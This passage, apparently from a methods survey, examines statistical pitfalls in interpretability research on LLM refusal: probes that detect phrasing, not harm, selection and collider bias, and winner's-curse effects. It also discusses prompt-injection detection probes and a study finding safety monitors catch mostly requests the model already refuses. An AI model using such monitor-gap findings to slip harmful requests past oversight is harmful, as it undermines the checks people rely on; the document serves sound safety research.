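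The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. They labelled most prompts from unfamiliar collections as benign, including the malicious ones. Their accuracy was 79% to 95% on an unfamiliar benign collection, but only 0% to 43% on malicious prompts from two other collections.

Wang and colleagues then tried classifiers that count words and short phrases without using the model's activations. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections, and usually above 95%. A probe could therefore have come close to its measured accuracy by detecting vocabulary. This doesn't prove that the probes worked that way, since two classifiers can reach the same score by different means.

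Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence by rewriting the prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure and length. For instance, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that detected harmfulness would classify the new prompts as benign, but these probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

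The XSTest benchmark includes safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of these requests as malicious.

The rewriting experiment crosses content with phrasing but leaves one combination out:

| Share flagged as malicious | Phrasing of the malicious prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | 99% to 100% | Not tested |
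| **Harmless content** | 63% to 92% | 0% to 17% |

Replacing the content lowered the share of flagged prompts by roughly 7 to 37 percentage points, depending on the test. Paraphrasing lowered it by a further 58 to 77 points in the tests that included it, so phrasing mattered a lot. Harmfulness may not have mattered at all, because replacing the content also removed alarming words. Testing the probes on paraphrases of the original harmful prompts would have shown whether they could detect harmful content without the usual phrasing. "Phrasing" here means anything GPT-4o changed when it paraphrased, which may include more than sentence structure.

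The pattern did not depend on the classifier type, the layer, or whether the model had been chat-trained. Even in the first layer, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar collections. A model has barely begun to process a prompt at that point, so it is unlikely that the probes were detecting a judgement about harm.

These results count against the claim that an accurate probe has found a representation of harmfulness. They provide much less evidence about how the model decides to refuse, because Wang and colleagues compared malicious prompts with benign ones, not prompts the model refused with prompts it complied with, and they did not intervene on activations. The model could refuse because of harmfulness and represent it in a direction that the probe ignored, since phrasing was enough to separate the training prompts. The model could also rely partly on phrasing when it decides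 whether to refuse.

Wang and colleagues favour the view that the models understand harmfulness. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. But these prompts came from the original collections, where word counts can also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Asking about the rewritten prompts would have been a better test, because the models may have classified the originals by their alarming words alone.

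Later work suggests that probes can learn something beyond vocabulary if the training prompts require it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes' AUC, the probability of ranking a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On prompts from other benchmarks, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

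Confounding may not fully explain why probes do badly on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which dataset-specific shortcuts did not causally account for the drop in performance. Even so, the paper does not claim that its own probe detects harmfulness.

### Head scores that followed the prompt

Scores for individual attention heads can have the same problem. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method for finding heads that cause social bias. The method has a model answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges, so comparing the two is close to comparing complied and refused prompts. The method scores each head separately on the unfair and fair responses, then selects heads that score high only on the unfair ones.

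Alam first suspected that the scores reflected the length of the response, since naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to do so. To check this, Alam computed a second set of scores that contrasted long responses with short ones and ignored fairness. The two sets correlated at −0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Four more checks on the recorded data also supported this explanation.

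An experiment then showed that this explanation was wrong. Alam put the same 60 questions to the Qwen model in four ways, including one that asked for a single short sentence and one that asked for a detailed explanation. This produced the short fair responses and long unfair ones that the original data lacked. Among the short responses, which averaged ten tokens, length explained just 1% of the variation in the score, while the score still had a correlation of about 0.7 with the fairness label. Across all four ways of asking, the prompt used explained 64% of the variation. Length alone explained 43% and the label 27%. (These figures overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%.)

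The correlation with the label doesn't show that the heads respond to bias, because in 59 of the 60 short responses the label matched whether the response mentioned one of the social groups. A head that responds only to words such as "women" would produce nearly the same scores as a head that responds to bias, and no analysis of these responses could reliably tell them apart.

Alam could not determine which difference between the prompts mattered, because the wording, the position of the instruction and the response format all changed together. The scores also came from the response tokens, unlike a difference in means taken before the response begins. But comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it complied with carries a similar risk of confounding whenever the two sets come from different datasets or templates.

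A confounded score can still identify a component that affects the model's behavior. Alam also removed the heads that scored high only on fair responses. In the main test on the two models, 21 responses changed from declining to picking a group, and none changed the other way. Removing the heads that the method identified as sources of bias did not make either model fairer. The method could find heads that affect whether a model declines, but the scores could not show what those heads respond to.

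### Making the prompts comparable

A minal pair consists of two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a question about killing a Python process and a question about killing a person. The structure and most of the words are the same, so they cannot explain a difference in the outcome. But the pair doesn't settle whether M causes refusal. If the model refuses only one prompt and M differs between them, the changed words affected both M and refusal, which makes them a confounder. M may have caused the refusal or only responded to the word "person". A small edit can also change several things at once. This one makes the request harmful and also changes the topic from computing to violence.

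Minimal pairs can still remove many unwanted differences. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers that detect instructions planted in the text an AI agent reads. The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: copies of the text without the planted instruction, and look-alikes with a harmless request in the same position and format. False alarms fell from 59% to 17% on the copies and from 95% to 11% on the look-alikes. But the retrained classifier missed more of the plain attacks in new applications.

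Researchers who already have a set of prompts can match them, as in the imperative example, or stratify them. Stratifying means estimating the effect of M separately within groups of prompts that share a feature, then averaging the groups according to their size. For a confounder C, the formula is

$$P(R = 1 \mid do(M = m)) = \sum_c P(R = 1 \mid M = m, C = c)\,P(C = c).$$

*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which formulas of this kind hold. Within each group, the value of M must be unrelated to anything else that affects refusal. Every value of M being compared must occur in every group, a condition known as positivity or overlap. A given value of M must have the same effect whether it occurs naturally or is set by a researcher.

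The imperative example fails the overlap condition because M is 1 on every imperative prompt. The condition would hold if M were 1 on only 80 of the 120 imperative prompts and on 16 of the 80 others. Suppose also that, for both values of M, the refusal rate is 75% on imperative prompts and 12.5% on the rest. The raw refusal rates are then 65% when M = 1 and 37% when M = 0. The formula gives 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50% for both values, which correctly indicates no effect.

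Matching and stratifying control only for measured features, and they become impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, more than the number of prompts in many studies, so most groups would lack refused prompts, answered prompts, or both.

A negative control is a comparison that should show no difference if the proposed explanation is right. For the imperative example, a researcher could compare commands with questions among harmless prompts that the model always answers. M would still differ by 1, so it must respond to something other than refusal. Classifiers that use only the text serve a similar purpose, as do control tasks, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes as a way to check that a probe has found structure in the model and has not merely learned the task itself. Controls can also mislead, as when the length scores that Alam computed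 as a control pointed to the wrong confounder. Alam concludes that a check on recorded data can show that a score is confounded, but not what confounds it.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. If a hidden feature raises M by $\delta$, and a share $p_1$ of refused prompts and $p_0$ of complied prompts have that feature, it creates a difference of $\delta(p_1 - p_0)$ between the groups. Suppose a difference of 0.2 remains after matching on phrasing. A feature that raises M by 0.5 could explain all of it if it were 40 percentage points more common among refused prompts. Four features that each raise M by 0.5 and are each 10 points more common among refused prompts would have the same combined effect. Even if a single 40-point imbalance may be unlikely, several smaller ones could explain the result, because prompts can differ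 in any number of small ways.

### Why holding the whole prompt constant doesn't work

Since nobody can list every feature of a prompt that might matter, it is tempting to hold the entire prompt constant. That would rule out every difference in topic, wording or length. But it creates a new problem:

1. The researcher wants to compare runs that have the same prompt $x$ but different values of M, to see whether they differ in refusal.
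2. At the last token of the prompt, M is the same on every run. Call this value $m(x)$.
3. The probability that M equals $m(x)$ is therefore 1, and the probability of any other value is 0.
4. The stratifying formula needs the refusal rate on prompt $x$ for some other value of M. No such run exists, so this rate is undefined.

Chatton and colleagues distinguish gaps in the data that arise by chance from structural gaps, where a combination cannot occur. Extrapolation can sometimes deal with a chance gap, but no statistical procedure can repair a structural one, and running the prompt more times won't help either. The usual options are to ask about a different population or redefine the effect.

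The same difficulty occurs in research on how people respond to text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, give the example of whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's topic may affect both its tone and the speed of the reply, but a researcher can't control for topic by holding the full text constant, because the text determines the tone. Gui and Veitch propose adjusting only for the parts of the text that confound the comparison, and leaving out the parts that reveal the tone but don't otherwise affect the reply. Tone can then vary among otherwise comparable emails, a condition called overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) similarly separates the words that confound the comparison, for which overlap may hold, from the whole text, for which it may appear to fail.

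For activations, this approach would require some feature of the prompt that changes M but has no other route to refusal. If adding a comma raised M and affected nothing else relevant to refusal, prompts with and without the comma would provide a fair comparison. But to know that the comma has no other route, a researcher would already need to understand a good deal about how the model refuses. And if M depends only on phrasing, as in the imperative example, and phrasing is also the confounder, then correctly adjusting for phrasing removes all the variation in M.

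### Variation from sampled reasoning

Reasoning models add another source of variation. They write out a chain of thought before they answer, and random sampling can produce different reasoning from the same prompt. Activations recorded during or at the end of the reasoning can therefore differ between runs.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the reasoning matters in four open models. They assembled 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks, including clearly harmful and borderline requests, and added 500 more borderline ones for this analysis. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain of thought. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

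They then compared two standard deviations. One covers all the answers to a prompt, up to 25 of them. The other covers only the answers that follow the same chain of thought. If the model had already settled the outcome before it began to reason, fixing the chain of thought should make little difference. In fact, the average spread fell in all four models:

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
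|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. If 24 answers score 0 and one scores 1, the overall standard deviation is 0.20. If those answers are split into five groups of five, four groups have no spread, so the average standard deviation within groups is only 0.08. This artefact could explain much of the fall in the first three models, though not the much larger fall in GPT-OSS-20B. Randomly shuffling the answers to each prompt among its chains of thought would show the size of the artefact.

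Results on individual prompts are more convincing. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts in both models they studied sentence by sentence on which some chains of thought almost always led to refusal and others almost always led to compliance. If a prompt had five chains of thought with five answers each, and 10 of the 25 answers complied, chance alone would put all ten under just two chains about once in 327,000 times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often decided the outcome, and opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to consistently opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually.

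Researchers can compare activations from runs of a single prompt, some of which end in refusal and some in compliance. The prompt's topic, phrasing, length and harmfulness are the same in every run, so they cannot confound the comparison. Sampling also randomly assigns a chain of thought to each run, so a researcher can conclude that the reasoning text affects refusal, as Yamaguchi and colleagues do.

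The lottery assigns the text, however, and not the activation M. The text T becomes the new confounder:

```
T (sampled reasoning) ──> M ──?──> R
│                                  ^
└───── the rest of the model ──────┘
```

If the chain of thought states a decision to refuse, those words will probably change M. But the model's attention heads can also draw on those words directly while it writes the answer, or on other activations they produced. M could therefore be higher in every run that ends in refusal and still have no effect on the answer. Holding the reasoning constant along with the prompt brings back the overlap problem, because the two together determine M.

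Recording M earlier, for example after the first sentence, leaves fewer words that could confound the comparison. Text written after that point can be a mediator, because M may influence which words the model writes next, and those words may lead it to refuse. Comparing only runs with the same later text could therefore remove the effect the researcher is looking for.

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions by contrasting prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, rather than by comparing activations within a prompt. This reintroduces all the differences between prompts and adds selection effects from choosing prompts by outcome. A comparison within prompts would avoid the differences between prompts, but to isolate M from the reasoning text, a researcher would have to overwrite M while leaving the prompt and the text unchanged.

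## Selection effects from choosing prompts and components by outcome

Researchers rarely analyse every prompt they run. They may drop the prompts with unclear responses or keep only the refusals, and then report the layer or attention head with the clearest result. A selection effect is a change in a result caused by such choices of prompts or components.

Selection is a different problem from confounding. A confounder can mislead researchers even when they have analysed every prompt they care about. Selection changes the sample, and with it the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. The average activation on harmful prompts is one quantity, and the average on refused harmful prompts is another. Someone who keeps only the refusals can calculate the second perfectly and still be wrong about the first. (Filtering by outcome can also create an association between two unrelated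 causes of refusal, called collider bias.)

### How far a filter moves an average

Let A be the property a researcher measures, such as whether a detector fires (1) or stays silent (0), and let C be 1 for the prompts the researcher keeps and 0 for the rest. The average of A over all prompts is $E[A]$. Because the product AC equals A on kept prompts and 0 on dropped ones, the average over kept prompts is $E[AC]/P(C=1)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

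$$E[A \mid C=1] - E[A] = \frac{E[AC] - E[A]\,P(C=1)}{P(C=1)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

The covariance is positive if A tends to be higher on the kept prompts. The derivation requires no causal assumptions, and A can be any number, including an activation.

Suppose a researcher runs a detector on 100 harmful prompts:

| | Refused | Complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector fires** | 63 | 7 | 70 |
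| **Detector silent** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The detector fires on 70% of all the prompts and on 63 of the 75 refused prompts, or 84%. The covariance is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.105, and dividing by 0.75 gives the gap of 14 percentage points.

A researcher who kept only the prompts the model complied with would find a firing rate of 28%, which is 42 points too low. The covariance has the same size as before but the opposite sign, and the divisor is now 0.25, the share of prompts kept. A given covariance therefore moves the average further when the filter keeps fewer prompts. If the model refused every prompt, keeping only refusals would drop nothing and the gap would be zero.

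The detector fires on 84% of refusals, but it is wrong to present that figure as its firing rate on harmful prompts. The gap also doesn't establish whether the detector causes refusals.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives this identity for tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. Researchers sometimes run these tests only on questions the model answered correctly. To measure the effect of this restriction, Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with linked steps, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so on 507 of 1,000 problems (50.7%). Among the 515 problems whose original version it had solved, it did so on 299 (58.1%), which is 7.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to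 10.4).

The filter also raised the scores of three other models, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant on its own. One explanation is that the filter favours easy problems, on which the change also hurts performance less. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 43% of the gap in GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

The identity is arithmetic, so it applies to refusal, but the 7.4-point gap does not carry over because its size depends on how closely the property and the filter are related in a particular model and set of prompts. Pan and Pan advise using every case whenever the property can be measured on every case. This is often impossible in reasoning tests outside arithmetic, where an edited problem may have no single correct answer. Activations at the end of a prompt are easy to measure on every case because the model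 computes them whether it then refuses or complies.

### Keeping only the expected outcomes

A common filter keeps harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. Joad and colleagues used this filter when searching for refusal features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They compared how often each feature was active in those two groups. They left out the other two groups because they wanted to isolate activity related to refusal, and they considered the model to be already behaving anomalously when it complies with a jailbreak or refuses a harmless request.

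The filter gives a clean contrast, but it also makes harm and refusal perfectly correlated. Let H be 1 for harmful prompts and R be 1 for refused ones, and suppose the average activation of a component in each group is

$$E[M \mid H, R] = \alpha H + \beta R.$$

The average is $\alpha + \beta$ on harmful-refused prompts and 0 on harmless-complied ones, so the filtered sample shows only the sum. A component that follows harm alone ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) gives the same result as one that follows refusal alone ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$). No analysis of this sample can separate the two, because H equals R on every prompt in it. The discarded prompts would separate them, because the average is $\alpha$ on harmful-complied prompts and $\beta$ on harmless-refused ones.

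The same is true of a difference-in-means vector. Writing $\bar{h}$ for the average activation of a group,

$$\bar{h}_{\text{harmful-refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless-complied}} = \big(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful-refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful-complied}}\big) + \big(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful-complied}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless-complied}}\big).$$

The first bracket compares outcomes among harmful prompts, and the second compares harmful with harmless prompts among those the model answered. The filtered vector is the sum of the two. Joad and colleagues also computed the first-bracket vector and found that its cosine similarity to the filtered vector averaged 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, since repeated samples of either vector had a similarity of 0.92 or higher to that vector's reference.

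Other researchers filter differently, or not at all. The published code for the original refusal-direction experiment uses refusal scores to drop prompts with unexpected outcomes from the training and validation sets, but not from the evaluation sets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) sorts 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts by label. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also sorts by label, and filters only to remove overlap with the benchmarks it uses later. Sorting by label avoids selection by outcome, but it can't separate harm from refusal when the two nearly coincide.

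Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only the prompts on which at least 80% of the 25 sampled responses clearly refused or at least 80% clearly complied. This removes doubtful labels but also borderline prompts, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a model refuses three equally common kinds of prompt 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, and M is 0, 1 and 2 on them respectively. Over all responses, M averages 1.6 before refusals and 0.4 before answers, a difference of 1.2. Dropping the middle kind and comparing the consistently refused prompts with the consistently answered ones gives a difference of 2.

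To reduce the influence of harmful content, *ALTSTEER* compares only harmful prompts, so the harm label can't explain the difference. But prompts with the same label can differ in how strongly they activate whatever the model uses to represent harm.

### Harm readings on refused and answered requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this variation by preparing indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent of each request the same. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied.

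The harm reading is how far a request's activation extends along the difference in means between 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Karne took it at the last token of the request and expressed it in standard deviations of the reading on 10,000 harmless prompts. The last column below combines the refused and answered groups according to their sizes:

| Wording | Refused | Answered | All requests |
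|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect** | 3.06 | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| **Direct** | 3.86 | 1.54 | 3.61 |
| **Blunt** | 4.90 | 1.52 | 4.84 |

Keeping only the refused requests would raise the average reading by 0.97 for indirect wording but by only 0.06 for blunt wording. The model refused nearly all of the blunt requests, so few of them would be removed.

The readings also show why restricting a comparison to harmful prompts, as *ALTSTEER* does, may not isolate refusal. All of these requests were harmful, yet the refused ones had readings 1.8 to 3.4 standard deviations higher than the answered ones. Subtracting one group's activations from the other's could therefore produce a vector that includes much of the model's harm reading.

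Selection also affects how well safety monitors appear to work. With indirect wording, a linear probe on the model's activations flagged 67% of the refused requests and 21% of the answered ones, or 43% overall. Testing the probe only on refusals would give 67%, but the relevant figure for a company that relies on it to catch requests the model answers is 21%. All seven monitors in the main comparison, four of which read only the text, caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones at every level of wording.

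The model might answer milder requests, which monitors are also less likely to flag. Karne checked this for the four text monitors by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories, such as fraud and violence. In every category, the monitors together caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the result, though severity could still vary within a category.

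The effect of wording is clearer, because the same 647 requests appear in every row of the table. Their average harm reading rises by about 2.7 standard deviations from indirect to blunt wording. Karne also reports a shift of 3.8 for the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered in a softer version. Those requests were selected because their outcome changed with the wording, so the 2.7 is a better guide to the effect of rewording on a typical request in the set.

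### Sampling by outcome on purpose

Epidemiologists often deliberately choose their sample by outcome. To study a rare disease, they can recruit people who have it (cases) and a similar number who don't (controls), then compare the two groups' past exposures. This is much faster than following thousands of healthy people until a few fall ill. A balanced set of prompts the model refused and prompts it complied with has the same design.

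In the detector example, the odds of refusal are 63 to 7 when the detector fires and 12 to 18 when it is silent. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.5. Now suppose a researcher balances the sample by keeping all 25 complied prompts and a representative third of the refused ones, 21 on which the detector fires and 4 on which it doesn't:

| | All 100 prompts | Balanced sample of 50 |
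|---|---|---|
| **Refusal rate when the detector fires** | 90% | 75% |
| **Refusal rate when it is silent** | 40% | 18% |
| **Odds ratio** | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| **Firing rate on refused prompts** | 84% | 84% |
| **Firing rate on complied prompts** | 28% | 28% |

The refusal rates change because the researcher, not the model, has decided how common refusals are. The odds ratio survives because the sampling fractions cancel. If the researcher keeps a share $s_1$ of refused prompts and $s_0$ of complied ones, then

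$$\frac{(63 s_1)(18 s_0)}{(7 s_0)(12 s_1)} = \frac{63 \times 18}{7 \times 12} = 13.5.$$

Balancing the sample also leaves the outcome contrast unaffected, since the contrast only uses averages within each group. For the same reason, the slope of a logistic-regression probe is unchanged if the logistic model is correct. Only the constant term changes, by $\log(s_1/s_0)$, so the probe's predicted probabilities of refusal will be wrong on ordinary prompts. If the sampling fractions are known, weighting can correct the distortions that balancing introduces. For example, counting each refused prompt in the balanced sample three times restores the refusal rates of 90% and 40%.

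The cancellation works only if the chance of keeping a prompt depends on its outcome and nothing else related to the component. The filter for expected outcomes breaks this condition because it keeps refused prompts that are harmful and drops refused prompts that are harmless. For example, if a component fires on every harmful prompt and no harmless one, and the model refuses 75 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones, the odds ratio between firing and refusal is (75 × 95) / (25 × 5) = 57. After filtering, the component fires on every prompt the model refused and none that it complied with, so the odds ratio is infinite.

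Even a preserved odds ratio is still only an association. Case-control sampling saves effort without removing confounding.

### Ablation tests on prompts the model already refused

Selection by outcome also affects experiments that intervene on the model. In one ablation test, Joad and colleagues used only harmful prompts that each model had already refused, and counted how many it stopped refusing. The test sets therefore differed between models, with 232 prompts for Qwen-7B, 227 for Gemma-2-9B and 203 for Llama-3-8B. In a footnote on related tests, they acknowledge that some of the drop in safety refusals is expected because they chose prompts that the models had refused.

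The refusal rate in such a test starts at 100% and can only fall. If the model samples its responses at random, the rate will fall even without an intervention. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts with probability 0.8. It refuses about 80 of them on the first run. If a researcher reruns those 80 on the same unchanged model, it refuses about 64, a fifth fewer.

Always taking the most probable token prevents this. But the model will have only just refused some of the kept prompts. Almost any disturbance might turn those refusals into answers, and the test includes no answered prompts that could become refusals and offset them. In the earlier example, where removing M turned ten refusals into answers and ten answers into refusals, a test on refused prompts would find only the ten refusals that became answers.

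This selection is appropriate for testing necessity, which concerns the prompts that a model refuses. The result does not estimate the effect on the overall refusal rate, and it needs a comparison with a disturbance of similar size, such as removing a random vector. Joad and colleagues also built a test set with 50 prompts from each of the four groups, in which refusals can both appear and disappear. The 50% refusal rate at the start of that test results from the design and does not measure how often the model normally refuses.

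### Picking the best of many components

Researchers select components as well as prompts. A search over 32 layers and five token positions compares 160 vectors, and a search over the attention heads in Llama-3 8B compares 1,024 heads. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyze Gemma. They ranked 16,384 features per layer by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it complied with, then used the top ten for steering.

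A measured effect is the true effect plus some error, so the largest measured effect among many components is probably an overestimate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If no component has any effect and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest measured effect averages about 2.1 standard errors with 32 components, 3.2 with 1,024 and 4.0 with 16,384.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* scores its candidate directions partly by the refusal rate on 32 harmful validation prompts after ablation. If the true rate is near 50%, a measurement on 32 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of 32 equally effective layers would look about 18 points better than it is. The real inflation would probably be smaller, because researchers test every layer on the same prompts, so the errors tend to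 rise and fall together. Luck could explain an attention head that seems to change the refusal rate by a few points, but not a direction whose removal ends nearly all refusals.

Choosing a site by its intervention effect causes a further problem, even when the measurements contain no error. Suppose researchers remove a vector at each layer in turn, find the largest drop in refusals at layer 12, and conclude that the model's refusal mechanism is there. The search would have returned some layer however the model worked. Removing a random vector only at layer 12 would be an unfair control, because the researchers chose that layer for the first vector's large effect there. A fair control would search all the layers for the one where removing the random vector reduces refusals most.

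In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studies whether a model's explanation of an answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. The study's rules forbid choosing a site by the outcome of an intervention, so Eftekharizadeh chose sites by what their activations represented, before looking at any intervention results. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* takes its refusal directions from layers at set fractions of the model's depth (36%, 62.5% and 75%). This also avoids choosing layers by outcome, as long as nobody tuned the fractions on the same results.

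These rules may miss the mechanism, because a property can be easy to read at a site that has little influence on the output. Searching for candidate sites by intervention effect is reasonable, provided that the selected site is then tested on different data.

### Testing on held-out data

The standard remedy is to choose the component on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Errors that favoured the chosen component in the first set are unlikely to recur in the second, so the second measurement is not inflated. Eftekharizadeh divides the data into three parts, one for developing methods, one for settling choices such as the site, and one for a single final test. If researchers try another layer after a disappointing final result, they are using the test data for selection. Eftekharizadeh applies the same reasoning to methods, arguing that if researchers try one after another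 until one succeeds, the success is not evidence.

The two sets must also not share closely related examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues divided their data by prompt, so all 25 answers to a prompt went into the same set. When Karne trained a monitor on the reworded requests, no version of a test request appeared in the training data. If the indirect version of a request had been in one set and the blunt version in the other, the test would have partly repeated the training data.

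Testing on held-out data does not correct for discarding prompts. If researchers apply the filter for expected outcomes to both the original and held-out sets, harm and refusal are perfectly correlated in both, so the contrast will replicate but remain ambiguous between the two. Held-out data also does not remove confounding. Wang and colleagues' probes did well on held-out prompts from familiar collections but failed on prompts from unfamiliar ones.

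Researchers can estimate how much of an effect comes from the search itself by repeating the whole procedure with scrambled labels. For refusal, they would randomly reassign the labels "refused" and "complied", compute a new vector, choose a layer as before and measure the effect on held-out prompts. Eftekharizadeh applied this kind of control to a direction meant to represent a misleading hint the model had seen. In the model where the direction had its largest effect, it clearly outperformed a random direction with matching geometry in all three repetitions. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which hint the direction represented.

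## Collider bias from conditioning on refusal

Collider bias can make two unrelated causes of refusal look related to someone who studies only a model's refusals. If the model refuses a harmless request, something other than harm must have caused the refusal, perhaps an alarming word. Among refusals, the absence of one cause therefore makes the other more likely.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

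A collider is a variable with two or more causes, so two arrows in the causal graph meet at it. The three graphs below differ only in the direction of their arrows:

```
Confounder:   M <── C ──> R
Mediator:     M ──> B ──> R
Collider:     H ──> R <── W
```

Conditioning on a variable means holding it constant in the analysis. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, list three ways to do it: controlling for the variable in a regression, comparing cases within groups that share its value, and selecting only cases with a certain value. If the graphs contain no other arrows, conditioning on the middle variable has these effects:

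| Middle variable | Without conditioning | With conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| **Confounder** | The outer two are associated, though neither causes the other | The misleading association disappears |
| **Mediator** | The outer two are associated because one causes the other | The association disappears, which hides a real effect |
| **Collider** | The outer two are unrelated | A misleading association appears |

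*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic example. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients, because both put people in hospital. In *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016), Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn give a version in which 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Among hospital patients, the figure is 4.9% for people with diabetes and 3.3% for everyone else, an odds ratio of 1.5.

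*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) proposes using "selection bias" only for bias from conditioning on a common effect. Selection effects, as defined earlier, are broader and include, for example, the winner's curse, which involves no collider.

### Two independent reasons to refuse

Suppose a model has one component, H, that is active (1) when it recognises harm and another, W, that is active when it detects a trigger word such as "kill". Each is active on half of all prompts, independently of the other, and either is enough to make the model refuse. There are four equally common kinds of prompt:

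| Kind of prompt | H | W | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | Complied |
| **Harm only** | 1 | 0 | Refused |
| **Trigger word only** | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| **Both** | 1 | 1 | Refused |

Over all prompts, W is active half the time whether or not H is, so their correlation is zero. Now keep only the refusals, which removes the first row. H is active on two thirds of the remaining prompts, W is active on two thirds, and both are active on one third. Their covariance is

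$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = -\frac{1}{9}.$$

Each has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5.

The model has no arrow between H and W, so setting H to 0 would leave W unchanged on every prompt. Among refusals, however, W is active on 50% of the prompts where H is active and on 100% of the prompts where H is inactive. A researcher who looks only at refusals might wrongly conclude that H inhibits W, or that W is a backup that switches on when H is inactive. W does provide redundancy, like the second head in the either-head model, but on prompts with both features, W is active whether or not someone removes H.

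The same bias can affect methods that look for patterns within a group, such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Over all prompts, H and W vary equally and independently, so no direction has more variance than another. Among refusals, the direction "H minus W" accounts for 75% of the variance. A researcher might report that the model places refusals on a single scale from "harmful" to "trigger word", when it has two separate components.

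### What counts as conditioning on refusal

Comparing average activations between refused and complied prompts does not by itself create collider bias. Each average comes from one outcome group, which may look like conditioning on refusal. But the outcome contrast then compares the two groups, so it measures how a component is associated with refusal, not how two causes of refusal are associated with each other. In the example, H and W each average 0.67 on refused prompts and 0 on complied ones. Both contrasts correctly point to a component that affects refusal. (Confounding could still produce a contrast like this for a component that doesn't.)

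The bias enters when a researcher studies the association between causes in one of the following ways.

**Looking within one outcome group.** This is what produced the correlation of −0.5.

A linear regression that predicts W from H over all prompts gives a slope of 0. A researcher might add refusal as a control variable to find out whether the components are linked beyond their shared connection to refusal. The slope for H then becomes −0.5, according to a formula that Nguyen and colleagues derive.

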